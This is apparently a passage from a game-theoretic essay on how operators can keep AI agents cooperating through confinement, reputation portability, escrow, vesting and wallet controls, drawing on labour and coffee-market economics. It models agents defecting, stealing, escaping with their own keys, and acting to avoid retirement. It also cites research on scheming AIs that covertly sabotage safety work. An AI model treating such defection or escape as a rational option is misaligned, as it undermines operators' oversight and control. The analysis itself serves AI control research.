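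Tran Nhat and colleagues asked 239 people to choose among four workers, varying how many ratings each had earned on the site and how many were imported from another platform. Imported ratings attracted clients, but only about 35 percent as strongly as ratings earned on the site. In earlier experiments they review, imported ratings could reduce trust if they were low or came from an unrelated kind of platform. In one of these experiments, imported ratings helped only when they were for the same type of job and the worker had no ratings on the new site.

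These experiments used invented profiles. *Takeaway Trust*, which combines a survey with data on real sellers from an online marketplace, also found that consumers were generally receptive to imported ratings, though nobody had yet found a good way to display them.

An agent's record may lose value when the agent switches to a different type of work, even on the same platform. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, used data on more than a million tasks from the freelance site oDesk to predict how well workers would do. Their predictions were up to 25 percent more accurate when they accounted for the type of task behind each rating than when they used the feedback in simpler ways. A good record in customer service may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent programs.

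Clients who hire an agent for programming may not need its track record, since they can look up how well its model performs. The record matters more when an agent handles money or private data, because its past conduct is hard to infer from its model. An agent that loses its record can still sell work that clients can check for themselves.

### Should the record follow the agent?

If the record stays with the operator, every agent that leaves has to start again, even an honest one. If the record follows the agent, clients elsewhere can reward honest agents and avoid cheats. Suppose an agent with a good record earns 6 per period outside, a newcomer earns 4 and a known cheat earns 2. The table compares four arrangements, with staying worth 50.

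| The agent's record | Honest leaver earns | Cheat earns | Value of defecting | At δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients ignore it | 6 | 6 | 54 | Fails |
| It stays with the operator | 4 | 4 | 46 | Holds |
| It follows, but the agent can drop it | 6 | 4 | 46 | Holds |
| It follows, and the agent can't drop it | 6 | 2 | 38 | Holds |

Letting honest agents take their records with them does not weaken the deterrent in this example, because a cheat is no better off than when records stayed behind. It might be worse off, because clients have more reason to suspect an agent with no record once honest agents can show theirs. However, real clients may discount an imported record. If such a record closed only 35 percent of the gap between a newcomer and an established agent, an honest agent that left would earn 4.7 instead of 6.

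The conflict appears when outside work pays much better. Suppose an agent with a good record could earn 12 outside, a newcomer 8 and a known cheat 4. If the record stays behind, cheating is worth 62, so the agent cheats and leaves. If the record follows the agent and can't be dropped, cheating is worth 46 and leaving honestly is worth 60. The operator loses the agent either way, but with a portable record the agent does better by leaving without stealing anything.

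A record that follows the agent also gives power to whoever writes it. An operator could threaten a false report to make the agent accept lower pay, which is a form of hold-up. The operator gains nothing from the agent's lost earnings, so it has less reason to lie than one that could seize a balance, but the threat alone may be enough to make the agent accept. Friedman and Resnick assume that everyone sees an accurate history, but eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, which they apparently avoided for fear of getting it in return. Records from many clients would make one operator's false report less damaging.

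If an agent's identity key stays on the operator's hardware, a copy of the agent running elsewhere can't prove that the agent's track record is its own. If this lowers the copy's earnings from 6 to 4, the operator needs to detect only 40 percent of copies, instead of 60 percent, to make copying unprofitable.

### New standards for agent identity

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 so that agents from different companies could find each other and share tasks. Each agent has a "card", a file describing what it can do and how to reach it. The operator normally publishes the card on its own web domain, so an agent that leaves the operator also loses its listing.

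Verifiable credentials are easier for an agent to take with it when it leaves. An issuer signs a statement about the holder, for example that it completed 500 jobs without a complaint, and anyone can check the signature without asking the issuer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends such credentials for establishing trust between agents. An operator could give one to an agent that leaves on good terms. A credential that records misconduct is less useful, because the holder can choose not to show it.

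Registries deal with this by making the record public. ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, has one registry for agents' identities and another for client feedback. No platform owns the feedback, so none can withhold it as eBay did. But each identity is a transferable token, and the feedback stays with the token even if the software behind it changes. An operator that holds the token therefore keeps the reputation when its agent leaves and can assign the token to a different agent. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which skilled players sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes reputations less informative but not worthless. New registrations are also cheap, so a cheat can still return as a newcomer.

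Wang's design uses a new address for each transaction, so outsiders can't easily link an agent's payments to each other. This protects the owner's privacy, and it leaves the agent without a payment history to show anyone else.

The new standards therefore make identity and reputation more portable for whoever controls the keys. Gong expects a person or institution to remain the legal principal, and in commercial products the operator usually holds the keys. An agent under those arrangements still loses its name when it leaves. An agent that held its own keys could use the same registries to take its name and feedback with it.

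An operator can withhold keys from an agent, but it can't decide whether others will still deal with that agent. Tomašev and colleagues use "permeability" for how freely an economy of agents interacts with the human one. They argue that it results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls it. They expect it to be high unless people coordinate to change course.

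## Earnings that cannot be taken away

An operator may be able to decide whether an agent leaves with money, though it can't decide whether others will deal with the agent afterward. Money keeps its full value when the agent leaves, unlike knowledge of one firm's systems, and it can buy a host, a model or a new name. An operator that lets its agent earn can keep those earnings inside the relationship in several ways. In the table, a payment "vests" when the recipient gains the right to keep it even after leaving.

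| Arrangement | What the agent can do with the money | What it loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Spend it on the operator's services, such as extra computing time | All of it |
| Deferred or vesting pay | Nothing until a set date, then anything | Whatever has not yet vested |
| Escrow | Nothing until a third party or a program releases it | Whatever the release terms deny it |
| Spending limit on a wallet | Spend up to a cap, often only with approved recipients | The rest, if the operator holds the key |

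Suppose the agent in the running example has built up a balance of 8 that it forfeits by defecting. Cheating still brings in 30, but the agent loses the 8, so d is effectively 22. The threshold for δ falls from 0.83 to (22 − 10)/(22 − 6) = 12/16, or 0.75, so the agreement holds at δ = 0.8. A balance of 4 would be just enough, as with the earlier hostage.

A new agent has no balance to lose, so the operator has to limit what it can reach. Staying is worth 50 plus the balance B, and defecting is worth d + 24, so the agent keeps the agreement if d ≤ 26 + B. The operator could start with spending limits that cap d at 26, then let d rise by 1 for every 1 the agent adds to its balance.

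Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) reach a similar result for a buyer and a seller whose costs the buyer cannot see. A high-cost seller may be tempted to sell large quantities at high prices early on and then break the contract. The buyer can prevent this by starting with small quantities and postponing payment.

### Pay that comes late

The economist Edward Lazear argued in 1979 that a firm that finds it costly to monitor its workers can pay them less than the value of what they produce when they are young and more when they are old. A worker caught shirking loses the higher later pay, which gives workers a reason to work honestly. Pay can therefore rise with age even if productivity doesn't.

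Older workers on such a contract earn more than they produce, so they want to stay longer than the firm can afford. Lazear used this to explain mandatory retirement. Balan argues in a Federal Trade Commission working paper that firms made fewer of these contracts with young workers after the United States banned mandatory retirement.

Delayed pay should also be less common where a supervisor can easily check the work. Hutchens (1987), in *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts*, used repetitive tasks as a sign of such jobs and found that they were less likely to have pensions, mandatory retirement and long employment. An operator that can automatically test everything its agent produces likewise has little need to hold back pay.

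In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray (2002) proved a more general result for a model in which the employer always honours the current period's terms but the employee can take the pay and shirk. If the temptation to shirk is strong enough to matter, every efficient agreement eventually settles into the terms that are best for the employee. As long as the employer still expects future profit, it can promise some of it to the employee, who then has more to lose by shirking and works harder now.

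Suppose that h hours of work produce h, that the employee needs h²/20 in pay to make up for the effort, and that δ is 0.75. An employee who shirks keeps this period's pay, then loses the job and gets 3.6 per period elsewhere. If pay has to be the same in every period, the employer earns the most by asking for 7.5 hours per period and paying 7.35 for them. The employer then keeps 0.15 per period, a discounted total of 0.6.

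If the employer instead pays 3.6 in the first period and 9 in every later one, the employee will work 9 hours in every period. The employer makes a profit of 5.4 in the first period and nothing afterwards. The employee accepts the low first wage, which works like an entry fee, because the later wages make up for it.

### Why the operator may not pay

From the second period on, the employer in this example makes no profit from the employee. It could make another 5.4 by dismissing him and hiring someone new at 3.6. Workers who foresee this won't accept the low first wage. Ray acknowledges that if the employer can replace people at no cost, only terms that stay constant over time are sustainable. Deferred pay becomes possible again if future employees can see how the employer treated earlier ones, or if finding and training a replacement is expensive.

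Replacing an agent may cost an operator very little, because the operator can start a new copy of the same model with the old agent's memory files and an empty balance. A promise to pay an agent later is then believable only if later agents, or the people who deploy them, can see whether the operator paid the earlier ones.

In the two-sided version of the running example, the operator gains 5 by reneging and loses 8 in later periods. If it keeps the agent's balance on its own books, it can also seize that balance when it ends the relationship, so it can be trusted to owe the agent at most 3.

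| Balance the operator owes | Agent's threshold for δ | Does the agent keep the agreement at δ = 0.8? | Does the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.81 | No | Just |
| 4 | 0.80 | Just | No |
| 8 | 0.75 | Yes | No |

No balance keeps both the agent and the operator honest. The problem disappears if the balance is destroyed instead of seized, as in the earlier comparison. Otherwise, the operator can combine a modest debt with a spending limit. If it owes the agent 3 and caps d at 29, the temptation to cheat is just small enough for each side to stay honest.

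At δ = 0.8, the agent values a payment of 1 due next period at only 0.8, so the operator has to add 25 percent interest per period to keep the debt at its full value. If the interest goes unpaid, a debt of 3 grows to 7.3 in cash after four periods. The operator can keep the debt at 3 by paying the interest each period.

The operator can also put its money in escrow. If it deposits each period's pay before the work starts, it can no longer take the work and withhold the pay. If that was its only way to cheat, its temptation falls from 5 to zero, and the two sides' combined temptation falls from 25 to 20, below the limit of 24. Raising the agent's pay to 10.8 then works, although it failed without escrow.

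Wang proposes a version of this for agents that trade with each other. Both sides sign the same terms, and an outside escrow program can verify the signatures, so neither can change the terms afterwards. But checking signatures doesn't show whether a market report is any good. If the operator can get its deposit back by complaining about the work, it is again tempted to withhold the agent's earnings.

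### Savings held elsewhere

Everything so far assumes the agent's money is inside the relationship. An agent with savings elsewhere has less to fear from an operator whose only threat is to stop dealing with it. Economists worked out why by studying governments that borrow abroad, since foreign lenders often can't seize a government's property.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that the threat of losing its reputation and never being able to borrow again cannot by itself support lending to a small country that can save abroad. This threat had been a common explanation for why governments repay.

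Suppose a country borrows 8 in every bad year and repays 10 in the good year that follows, at an interest rate of 25 percent. It could instead stop repaying and put 6.4 in a foreign bank in every good year. With interest, each deposit would be worth 8 in the next bad year, the same amount the lenders would have advanced. The country would have the same protection as before and be 3.6 better off in every good year. Lenders foresee this, so they refuse to lend.

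Bulow and Rogoff's proof, in a 1988 working paper, also covers countries whose good and bad years are unpredictable. It starts from the point when the debt is largest relative to the country's future output. From then on, the country can stop repaying and use part of the money it owes to buy insurance abroad, paying in advance. The insurance pays out whenever the old lenders would have, and the country keeps the rest of the money.

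Reputation can therefore support debt only if the country cannot hold assets abroad. Otherwise, creditors need direct sanctions, such as seizing foreign assets or obstructing trade, and can safely lend no more than the sanctions would cost the country. Bulow and Rogoff also cite historical research suggesting that countries' access to credit depended on their trade and national income but not on whether they had repaid earlier loans.

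The result assumes that the foreign bank returns the deposit. If banks were as free to cheat as the borrower, the country would have nowhere safe to save, and some lending could still happen. Bulow and Rogoff also accept that a default might damage a country's other relationships, for instance by starting a trade war. That threat could support some debt, but only up to what the country would lose in the trade war.

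Savings that an agent keeps whether it stays or leaves do not change the threshold directly, because they add the same amount to both sides of the condition. They affect it only if they can replace something the operator provides. Suppose an agent that leaves without reserves has to stop work whenever its income falls short of its computing bill, so its outside option w is 6. If savings covered the bill in those periods and raised w to 8, the threshold would rise from 0.83 to 20/22, or 0.91.

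An operator that relies on loans or support during lean periods to keep its agent is therefore in the same position as the foreign lenders. The agent still has a reason to stay for things it can't buy, such as the operator's private data.

### Scrip, shared property and vesting

Coal companies in the United States once issued tokens or paper, called scrip, that miners could spend at the company store. The stores were very important in West Virginia, where a federal survey in the early 1920s found that nearly 80 percent of miners lived in company houses. Many people remember scrip as a trap that kept miners permanently in debt.

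The economist Price Fishback examined that reputation in 1986 and found it mostly undeserved. Prices in company stores were usually close to those in independent shops nearby. Miners generally drew scrip as an advance between paydays and received a large part of their earnings in cash. Many mines competed for workers, so a mine whose store overcharged had to offer higher wages to attract them. Miners in isolated camps may have fared worse.

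Miners who spent their scrip before payday had no stock of it to lose by leaving, so scrip probably affected where they shopped more than whether they stayed. An operator that pays in credit would have the same problem if its agent spent the credit at once. Even a large balance gives the agent little reason to stay if there is little worth buying with it. If the agent gets 2 of its 10 in credit that it values at half its face value, c falls to 9 and staying is worth 45. The balance it stands to lose would then have to be worth 9 instead of 4 to keep it from leaving.

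Israeli kibbutzim provide stronger evidence that property people can't take with them makes them stay. In these communities, members traditionally shared their income equally and owned the houses, land and factories in common. Equal sharing meant that skilled members could often earn more in a city, but a member who left could not claim a share of the property.

In the mid-1980s, Israel brought down inflation of around 400 percent a year, and many kibbutzim were left with debts they could not repay. Their common property was suddenly worth much less. A 2008 study by Ran Abramitzky found that the kibbutzim that lost more wealth in this crisis moved further from equal sharing. More productive members were more likely to leave, and wealthier kibbutzim were better at keeping them. By 2010, about 70 percent of kibbutzim had started paying members according to their work.

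The comparison is imperfect because badly run kibbutzim may have both lost more money and been worse places to live, but this is less of a concern because the crisis came largely from outside. A kibbutz also weakens its members' incentive to drive someone out and take what they leave behind. If 400 members share a forfeited balance of 8, each gains only 0.02. An operator could copy this by dividing forfeited balances among its other agents, but it would have to avoid cutting their pay by the same amount, since that would return the money to the operator.

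Vesting pay offers the cleanest test, because an accounting change led companies to let pay vest early for reasons that had little to do with the people receiving it. Until 2005, American companies could give executives stock options without recording most of their cost. When a new rule was about to make them record the cost of options that had not yet vested, more than 700 companies let options vest early, so executives could leave and keep them.

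Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) found that when companies sped up vesting, the share of chief executives who left voluntarily each year rose from 6 to 19 percent. Companies chose whether to speed up vesting, so those that did may have differed from the rest. The researchers addressed this by using differences in when the rule took effect, which depended on when each company's financial year ended.

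The study measures only departures, and an executive who stays for the money may still behave badly. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) found that companies' investment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest, probably because executives wanted a high share price when they sold. An agent about to receive a large balance may similarly try to look good on the day it vests. After that day, the agent in the running example again compares 54 with 50. Vesting a little in every period avoids both problems, as long as enough always remains unvested.

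### A separate currency for agents

An operator that pays in credit creates a small private currency. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have considered doing this for a whole economy of agents. Besides the economy's permeability, described earlier, they consider whether people build it deliberately or it emerges as agents spread. If it emerged unplanned and its boundary were fully permeable, agents would in effect be taking part in the ordinary economy.

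Their main reason for considering a separate currency is to contain crises. Automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in American share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010. Agents that trade and negotiate faster than people can react might cause something similar, and a separate currency would partly separate their transactions from everyone else's money.

They also see a community currency as a way to steer agents. A community could reward agents in it for work on a shared goal, or link it to shared computing power. If each user's agent started with the same amount, agents could bid for scarce resources on more equal terms, though a more capable agent would still bid better.

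However, they write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. They suggest allowing exchange between the two currencies under rules and some human oversight. Some designers of local community currencies recommend forbidding exchange altogether, while a looser version of this rule permits it up to a low limit.

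The same boundary would tie agents to their operators, though that is not Tomašev and colleagues' aim. In the running example, the agreement holds only if the agent would lose at least 4 by defecting. If the agent has 8 in credit, the operator can let it change up to 4 into ordinary money without breaking the agreement. The operator needs to set a minimum balance, because with only a limit on how much the agent can change per period, a patient agent could empty its balance over several periods and then defect.

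Agents could also get around the limit by trading with each other. An agent with credit could buy computing time from the operator and resell it to another agent for ordinary money, perhaps at a discount. The operator could make the credit non-transferable and stop agents from reselling what they buy, but the credit would then be worth less as pay.

### What an agent's wallet allows

In 2026, agents' wallets mostly hold stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep each worth a dollar. Allen and colleagues describe how agents can use them to make very small payments on the web. The web's designers reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required", but paying a few cents per page never caught on because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth it. An agent can decide instantly, following a policy its owner sets once. A protocol called x402 uses the 402 code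 to let software pay for what it requests, and the internet company Cloudflare lets websites charge AI crawlers for access.

Whoever holds a wallet's key controls its money. In AWS's payment service and Wang's design, both described earlier, the agent never holds the key. Wang's principle is that agents should be "economically capable but never economically sovereign".

An agent can technically make its own key, since a blockchain doesn't check who is opening an account. Suppose it does this and holds 100 in stablecoins that its operator doesn't control. The main stablecoin issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so at the request of authorities enforcing sanctions. The operator would have to persuade the issuer or a government to act, so it can't make this threat on its own. The agent could avoid the issuers by holding a currency such as ether, but ether's price can swing sharply.

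The agent's host may be a greater danger. Whoever runs the machine can usually read the key from its memory and spend the money, so an agent with a wallet on its operator's server keeps its money only as long as the operator chooses not to take it. The sealed computing environments described earlier would hide the key from the host, but if the agent had backed up its key on another machine, it would have to trust that machine's host too.

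Spending the money may also be difficult. Allen and colleagues explain that financial regulators mainly supervise the businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, so an agent that pays other agents directly may never face an identity check. But it will face one if it needs to pay a business that accepts only dollars.

A wallet also doesn't provide an income. If running the agent costs 10 per period, its 100 would last ten periods. After that, it would have to earn enough to cover its costs, like the self-funding agents discussed earlier.

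## Does confinement keep cooperation self-enforcing?

An agent that left with only its savings would eventually run out of money, but one that could also earn its keep would never have to come back. Confinement can prevent this only if six premises hold:

1. The agent weighs future payoffs.
2. The agent wants the things that the operator can withhold.
3. The relationship has a future.
4. The operator keeps its word.
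5. The agent cannot do better by cheating while it stays.
6. Confinement keeps the agent's outside option low, even as opportunities elsewhere grow.

If all the premises hold, the agent in the running example keeps the agreement at δ = 0.8 as long as w is at most 5. An operator can sometimes make up for a weak premise by paying more or checking more closely.

### Caring about what comes later

Lowering w works only on an agent that looks ahead, and a language model may not do so consistently. In Kang's simulations, the small model could not sustain cooperation when it predicted only the next move, but it could when its decision procedure had it infer the other player's strategy and compare long-run plans. He also reviews experiments in which minor prompt changes upset cooperation between language models. An agent's discount factor may therefore depend as much on its instructions and software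 as on its model, so updating the instructions or software could change it.

Confinement lets cooperation hold with a somewhat less patient agent, because the threshold for δ falls as w falls. But in the running example the threshold never falls below two thirds. An agent with a lower δ would take the 30 even if it had nowhere else to go, so the operator would have to limit d instead.

An operator has most reason to fear agents that plan, because an escape that takes weeks to prepare requires giving up something now for a later result. But an agent can plan for a goal without caring about its own income.

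Money and computing power are useful for most goals. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that even an AI that wanted only paperclips, a stock example of a misaligned AI, could work, invest and buy them. But an agent whose goal takes only a single act, such as publishing a file or damaging a competitor's system, needs nothing afterwards, so it doesn't care about w. If the act is worth more than 50 to it, the operator has to prevent the act.

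*Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that operators could sometimes satisfy a misaligned AI cheaply. It uses "schemer" to mean an AI that strategically works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Such an AI might care about its own well-being, or about a cause such as animal welfare, in which case a small donation could raise c. The operator would first have to find out what the agent wants, and the paper proposes that developers regularly ask their AIs whether they would like a deal.

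### When the operator plans to replace the agent

Developers replace their models often, and an agent may know this. Redwood Research expects an early scheming AI to foresee that more capable successors will make it obsolete. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that threatening advanced AI systems with legal penalties would add little deterrence, because they would already expect their owners to switch them off.

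The risk of retirement also makes leaving more attractive, because the old operator can't retire an agent that has left. Suppose the operator has a one-in-five chance of retiring the agent each period, and this alone sets the agent's discount factor at 0.8. Outside, the agent has only a one-in-twenty chance of having to stop each period. Future outside income is then worth 19w instead of 4w, so defecting is worth 30 + 19w, while staying is still worth 50. The agreement holds only if w is below about 1.05, so confinement that lowers w to 2 isn't enough.

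An announced retirement date is even worse, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of known endings. The operator could cut off the agent's access before the last period, as employers do with garden leave. But it would have to do so without notice, or the agent would treat its last day with access as the end.

The alternative is to give the agent something it can lose after it retires. When w is 2, an agent in its last period gets 10 by cooperating and 38 by defecting and escaping. A retirement payment worth 28 to the agent would make the two payoffs equal. The payment could go to a cause the agent cares about, or pay for running the agent again later.

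Redwood Research proposes that a foundation hold such payments in trust for the AI. It expects most of the money to stay invested until people have better tools to judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. This delay reduces the value of the payments more for an impatient agent than for a patient one. At δ = 0.8, a payment due ten periods after retirement would have to be about 261 to be worth 28 when the agent decides.

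### Whether the agent can trust the operator

The operator can cheat too, and an agent that expects to receive the promised 10 only some of the time has less reason to stay. With w at 5, the agent will cooperate only if it is certain the operator will pay. With w at 2, it needs an expected reward of just 7.6, so it will cooperate even if it thinks there is nearly a one-in-four chance each period that the operator won't pay. Confinement therefore makes agreements with an unreliable operator easier to sustain, which also gives the operator less reason to become reliable.

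Redwood Research considers credible commitment the main obstacle to deals with AIs. Developers sometimes train models on invented facts, so an AI may doubt that a deal is real. The people in a negotiation can also remember what the AI revealed, while the AI forgets by default. An operator can compensate for this doubt by offering more. If the agent thinks it has only an even chance of getting the 28 on retirement, the offer has to be 56, though a very large offer may be harder to believe.

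The operator could also pay immediately whenever it can check the result immediately, and build a record of doing so. With a foundation, the agent has to trust the trustees more than the developer. Redwood Research admits that the law isn't set up to bind trustees to an AI's interests, so developers would have to choose them carefully. The agent also couldn't sue the foundation, which is a problem with any third party that holds money for it.

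### Cheating without leaving

Even if w falls to 0, the operator has to catch half of all attempts to take the 30 from inside the relationship, compared with five in eight when w is 2. Confinement makes the punishment harsher but doesn't help the operator detect these attempts.

Confinement is more useful against small thefts. Suppose the agent can take an extra 2 in a period by overstating its costs. The operator has to catch one in eight of these thefts to deter them when w is 6, but only one in sixteen when w is 2.

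Some cheating is almost impossible to detect. Redwood Research describes a fictional model that wants power but finds every route to it too risky. The model does most of its work as asked but occasionally sabotages safety research, where poor results are hard to tell from dishonest ones. Confinement keeps the model from trying to take control, but the developer still loses much of what it wanted from the model. An operator in this position has to assign only work it can check or give the agent a reason to do well, such as a reward for results that hold up later.

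### Coffee farmers with more places to sell

Farmers in Rwanda can cheat a coffee mill in a similar way, by accepting its fertiliser and loans and then selling their harvest to someone else. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and relational contracts in the Rwanda coffee Chain*, studied what happened to agreements between mills and farmers when more mills were nearby. Courts did not enforce these agreements. A mill might supply inputs before the harvest, buy some coffee on credit, and later help with school fees or other expenses. Farmers had to trust the mill too, because it paid them part of the money for their harvest weeks later. In a 2019 survey, a third of the farmers who reported these second payments had known a mill to default on one.

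Mills may open where relationships are already good or bad, so comparing areas with many mills to areas with few would be misleading. Macchiavello and Morjaria used an engineering model from the early 2000s that identified good sites for mills based on factors such as water, slope and roads. Nobody had used the model to decide where to put mills, but it helps predict where they ended up. The researchers compared mills whose immediate surroundings were equally suitable but that had different numbers of good sites 5 to 10 kilometres away.

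One additional mill within 10 kilometres lowered an index of these informal practices by 0.28 standard deviations. Mills' processing costs, excluding the coffee itself, rose by about 7 percent, and the quality of their coffee fell. Farmers sold less coffee to mills overall and processed more at home, which brings in less money but lets them store coffee until they need cash. Farmers' revenue fell by about 8 percent, although this estimate is only marginally significant. The price mills paid them during the harvest rose by only about 1 percent.

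The new mills could weaken these agreements by giving the farmer another buyer and by reducing the first mill's profits. A mill near the farmer could do both, while one elsewhere in the area could only reduce profits. An additional competitor on the farmer's side of the mill lowered the index by 0.34 standard deviations, and one on another side lowered it by 0.22. The difference, about a third of the total, is the estimated effect of the farmer's temptation to sell elsewhere, though it is only marginally significant with this method. The rest came through the mill's profits, because a less profitable mill has less to lose by breaking its promises and is more likely to close.

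An operator that loses its customers to rivals is in a similar position. Confining its agent would not restore its profits, and the agent would have good reason to doubt that the operator would still be in business to pay it.

Rwanda later tried confinement itself, with a zoning policy that from 2016 required farmers to sell to one designated mill and mills to buy only within their own zones. Gerard's *Policies and Institutions in Rwanda's Coffee Sector* compared farmers whom the policy affected more with those it affected less, and found that zoning made mills more likely both to promise and to make second payments to the more affected farmers. But in a survey reported in AGLC's *Policy Advocacy Roundtable on Geographic Zoning in Rwanda's Coffee Sector* (2017), 62 percent of farmers named low prices as a main disadvantage of zoning. Of those who knew whether the policy applied to them, only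 21 percent said it benefited farmers like them.

Both results fit the theory, since confinement made the mills' promises more reliable but weakened the farmers' bargaining position. allAfrica reported that the government repealed the policy in June 2023 without explaining its reasons in detail.

*Competition and Relational Contracts* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2014), an early draft, presented its evidence as a justification for zoning and limits on new mills. The published article warns against reading the evidence as support for monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The mills in the study already faced more than six competitors on average, so the results do not show what would happen if a mill had none. The article instead recommends better contract enforcement, like that of Costa Rica's coffee institute, which monitors contracts between farmers, mills and exporters.

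### Defaulting when the price jumps

Blouin and Macchiavello, in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, studied what happens when cheating suddenly becomes more profitable. They used records of 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Each mill had agreed before the harvest to sell coffee to a foreign buyer, and a lender had lent it money based on that agreement. Some contracts fixed the price in advance, and others tied it to the world price. The researchers compared the price at delivery with the price forecast from futures markets when the mill signed.

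An unexpected rise of 10 percent in the world price increased defaults on fixed-price contracts by almost 3 percentage points, but had no such effect on contracts whose price followed the market. To rule out mills that were financially unable to deliver, the researchers looked at price rises after the harvest, when the mills had already paid their farmers. Defaults on fixed-price contracts were about 12 percentage points more likely if delivery was due in the week after a price jump than in the week before. They estimate that 42 to 59 percent of defaults on these contracts were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to.

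Buyers tended to offer fixed prices to mills they trusted more, so the comparison between the two kinds of contract is not random. The result is more striking because these trusted mills were the ones that defaulted when prices rose. Mills lost access to the lender after defaulting, but nearly all were still in business years later.

The price jump raised d, because a mill could sell that one shipment to another buyer for more. Contracts whose prices followed the market raised c at the same time, so a mill with one had nothing to gain by switching buyers. Hart's remedy of indexing the price relies on the same effect. But the mills lost protection against falling prices, and an agent that has to pay for computing would face the same risk under indexed pay.

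### Walking away in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can vary the outside option directly. In the experiment in Wilson and Wu's *At-Will Relationships*, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Either player could end the partnership. When both had the same outside option, its value made little difference to how often they cooperated, but it did affect whether they punished each other by cheating back or by leaving. This is consistent with the threshold formula, in which a change in w matters only if it crosses the critical value. In the running example, an agent cooperates whether w is 0 or 4.

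The published version, *At-will relationships* (2017), reports that when the partners had unequal outside options, the results could be very good or very bad, depending on how the partners divided the value when they separated. An operator and its agent will rarely have equal outside options, so this case is closer to theirs.

Binding people together helped them in two other experiments. In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, pairs worked on shared projects whose results depended partly on luck, and participants were better off overall when leaving was harder. Many left as soon as they could, often because they feared that their partner would exploit them or leave first. In *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships*, a supply-chain experiment, pairs who had to stay together earned more on average than pairs who could separate and find new partners. But the partners in these experiments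 were equals and the restrictions bound both of them, whereas an operator that confines its agent usually remains free to leave.

If partners can leave and start again with a stranger, they can protect themselves by building up cooperation gradually. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) gives an example in which full cooperation earns each player 8 per round, and a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 17. If everyone cooperated fully from the first round, a player could earn 17 every round by cheating each partner once and moving to the next. Suppose instead that each new pair plays a round worth 1 to each player, then a round worth 2, and then cooperates fully. A player who always cheats in the third round and then leaves earns 1, 2 and 17, an average of about 6.7 per round, which is less than the 8 from continuing to cooperate.

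An operator could put every agent that arrives from elsewhere through a similar opening phase. This works without confinement, but only if other operators do it too, because otherwise an agent can go straight to a more trusting one.

Fleischmann and colleagues also cite simulations in which learning agents could leave their partners, and most learned to leave those that cheated. Kang's language models could not leave their partners, so his simulations cannot measure the effect of an outside option.

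### An outside option that doubles every year

The last premise, that confinement keeps w low, becomes harder to satisfy as agents improve. Suppose the agent's outside option starts at 6 and doubles every year, and confinement removes two thirds of it. This leaves the agent with 2 now, 4 after one year and 8 after two. The agreement holds until the remainder passes 5, after log₂(5/2) ≈ 1.3 years.

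Halving the share of the outside option that gets past confinement makes the agreement last one more year. The agreement would last 2.3 years if confinement removed five sixths of the outside option, and 6.4 years if it removed 99 percent. Confinement that doesn't keep up with growth only postpones the problem, though the extra time may be quite valuable.

Without confinement, the operator has to pay at least 6 + 0.8w per period to prevent defection. The table compares this with the minimum pay when confinement always removes two thirds.

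| Years from now | Outside option | Left after confinement | Lowest pay without confinement | Lowest pay with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 48 | 16 | 48 | 18.8 |

In the last row, the unconfined agent could earn more outside each period than it could take by defecting, so the operator has to match the full 48 or the agent will leave.

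Confinement saves the operator 3.2 per period now and 12.8 in two years. The operator should spend no more than this on confinement, counting construction, maintenance, and the loss of any investment or useful work that a freer agent would have provided. Most of the saving comes out of the agent's pay.

The operator can raise pay only if the relationship produces enough to cover it. Suppose, as before, that the operator and agent together produce 15 per period and the operator could earn 3 alone. The operator can then pay at most 12. If it can commit to paying 12, perhaps through escrow, the agreement holds until w reaches 7.5, which means it lasts about four months without confinement and 1.9 years with it.

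The effect of a growing outside option therefore depends on why it is growing. If the agent is becoming more capable, it will probably also produce more for its operator. If the joint output of 15 also doubled every year, the operator could pay the unconfined agent 15.6 after one year and keep 14.4. But if the outside option is growing because hosts are getting cheaper or more rivals are hiring, output may not grow at all. Rwandan mills faced this situation when the second buyer arrived just as profits fell. An operator in that position can't solve the problem with pay, and confinement only delays it.

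A more capable agent might also be able to steal more. If d doubles every year along with w, the agreement holds for only about five months when a confined agent is paid 10. The operator has to keep tightening spending limits and access as the agent improves, or lose the benefit of having lowered w.

An agent that plans ahead and can predict the growth of its outside income will defect in the last period before that income passes 5. If the operator can predict that date too, the agreement unravels before then, as it does with an announced retirement. The operator can avoid this by committing in advance to raise pay as the date approaches. Uncertainty about the growth rate also helps, because neither side then knows exactly when the agreement will end.

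The doubling is an assumption, and growth may be faster. The best model's success rate on the freelance-work test described earlier more than doubled between July and November 2026, and w can rise even faster.

The two levers also fail differently. An operator that pays slightly too little can raise pay when it notices that rivals are offering more, but a break in confinement can raise w from 2 to 6 overnight. If the operator has used confinement to cut pay to 7.6, the agent will defect at once. An operator that keeps paying 10.8 gives up the saving of 3.2 per period, but the agreement would survive even if confinement failed completely today.

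### Rights instead of restrictions

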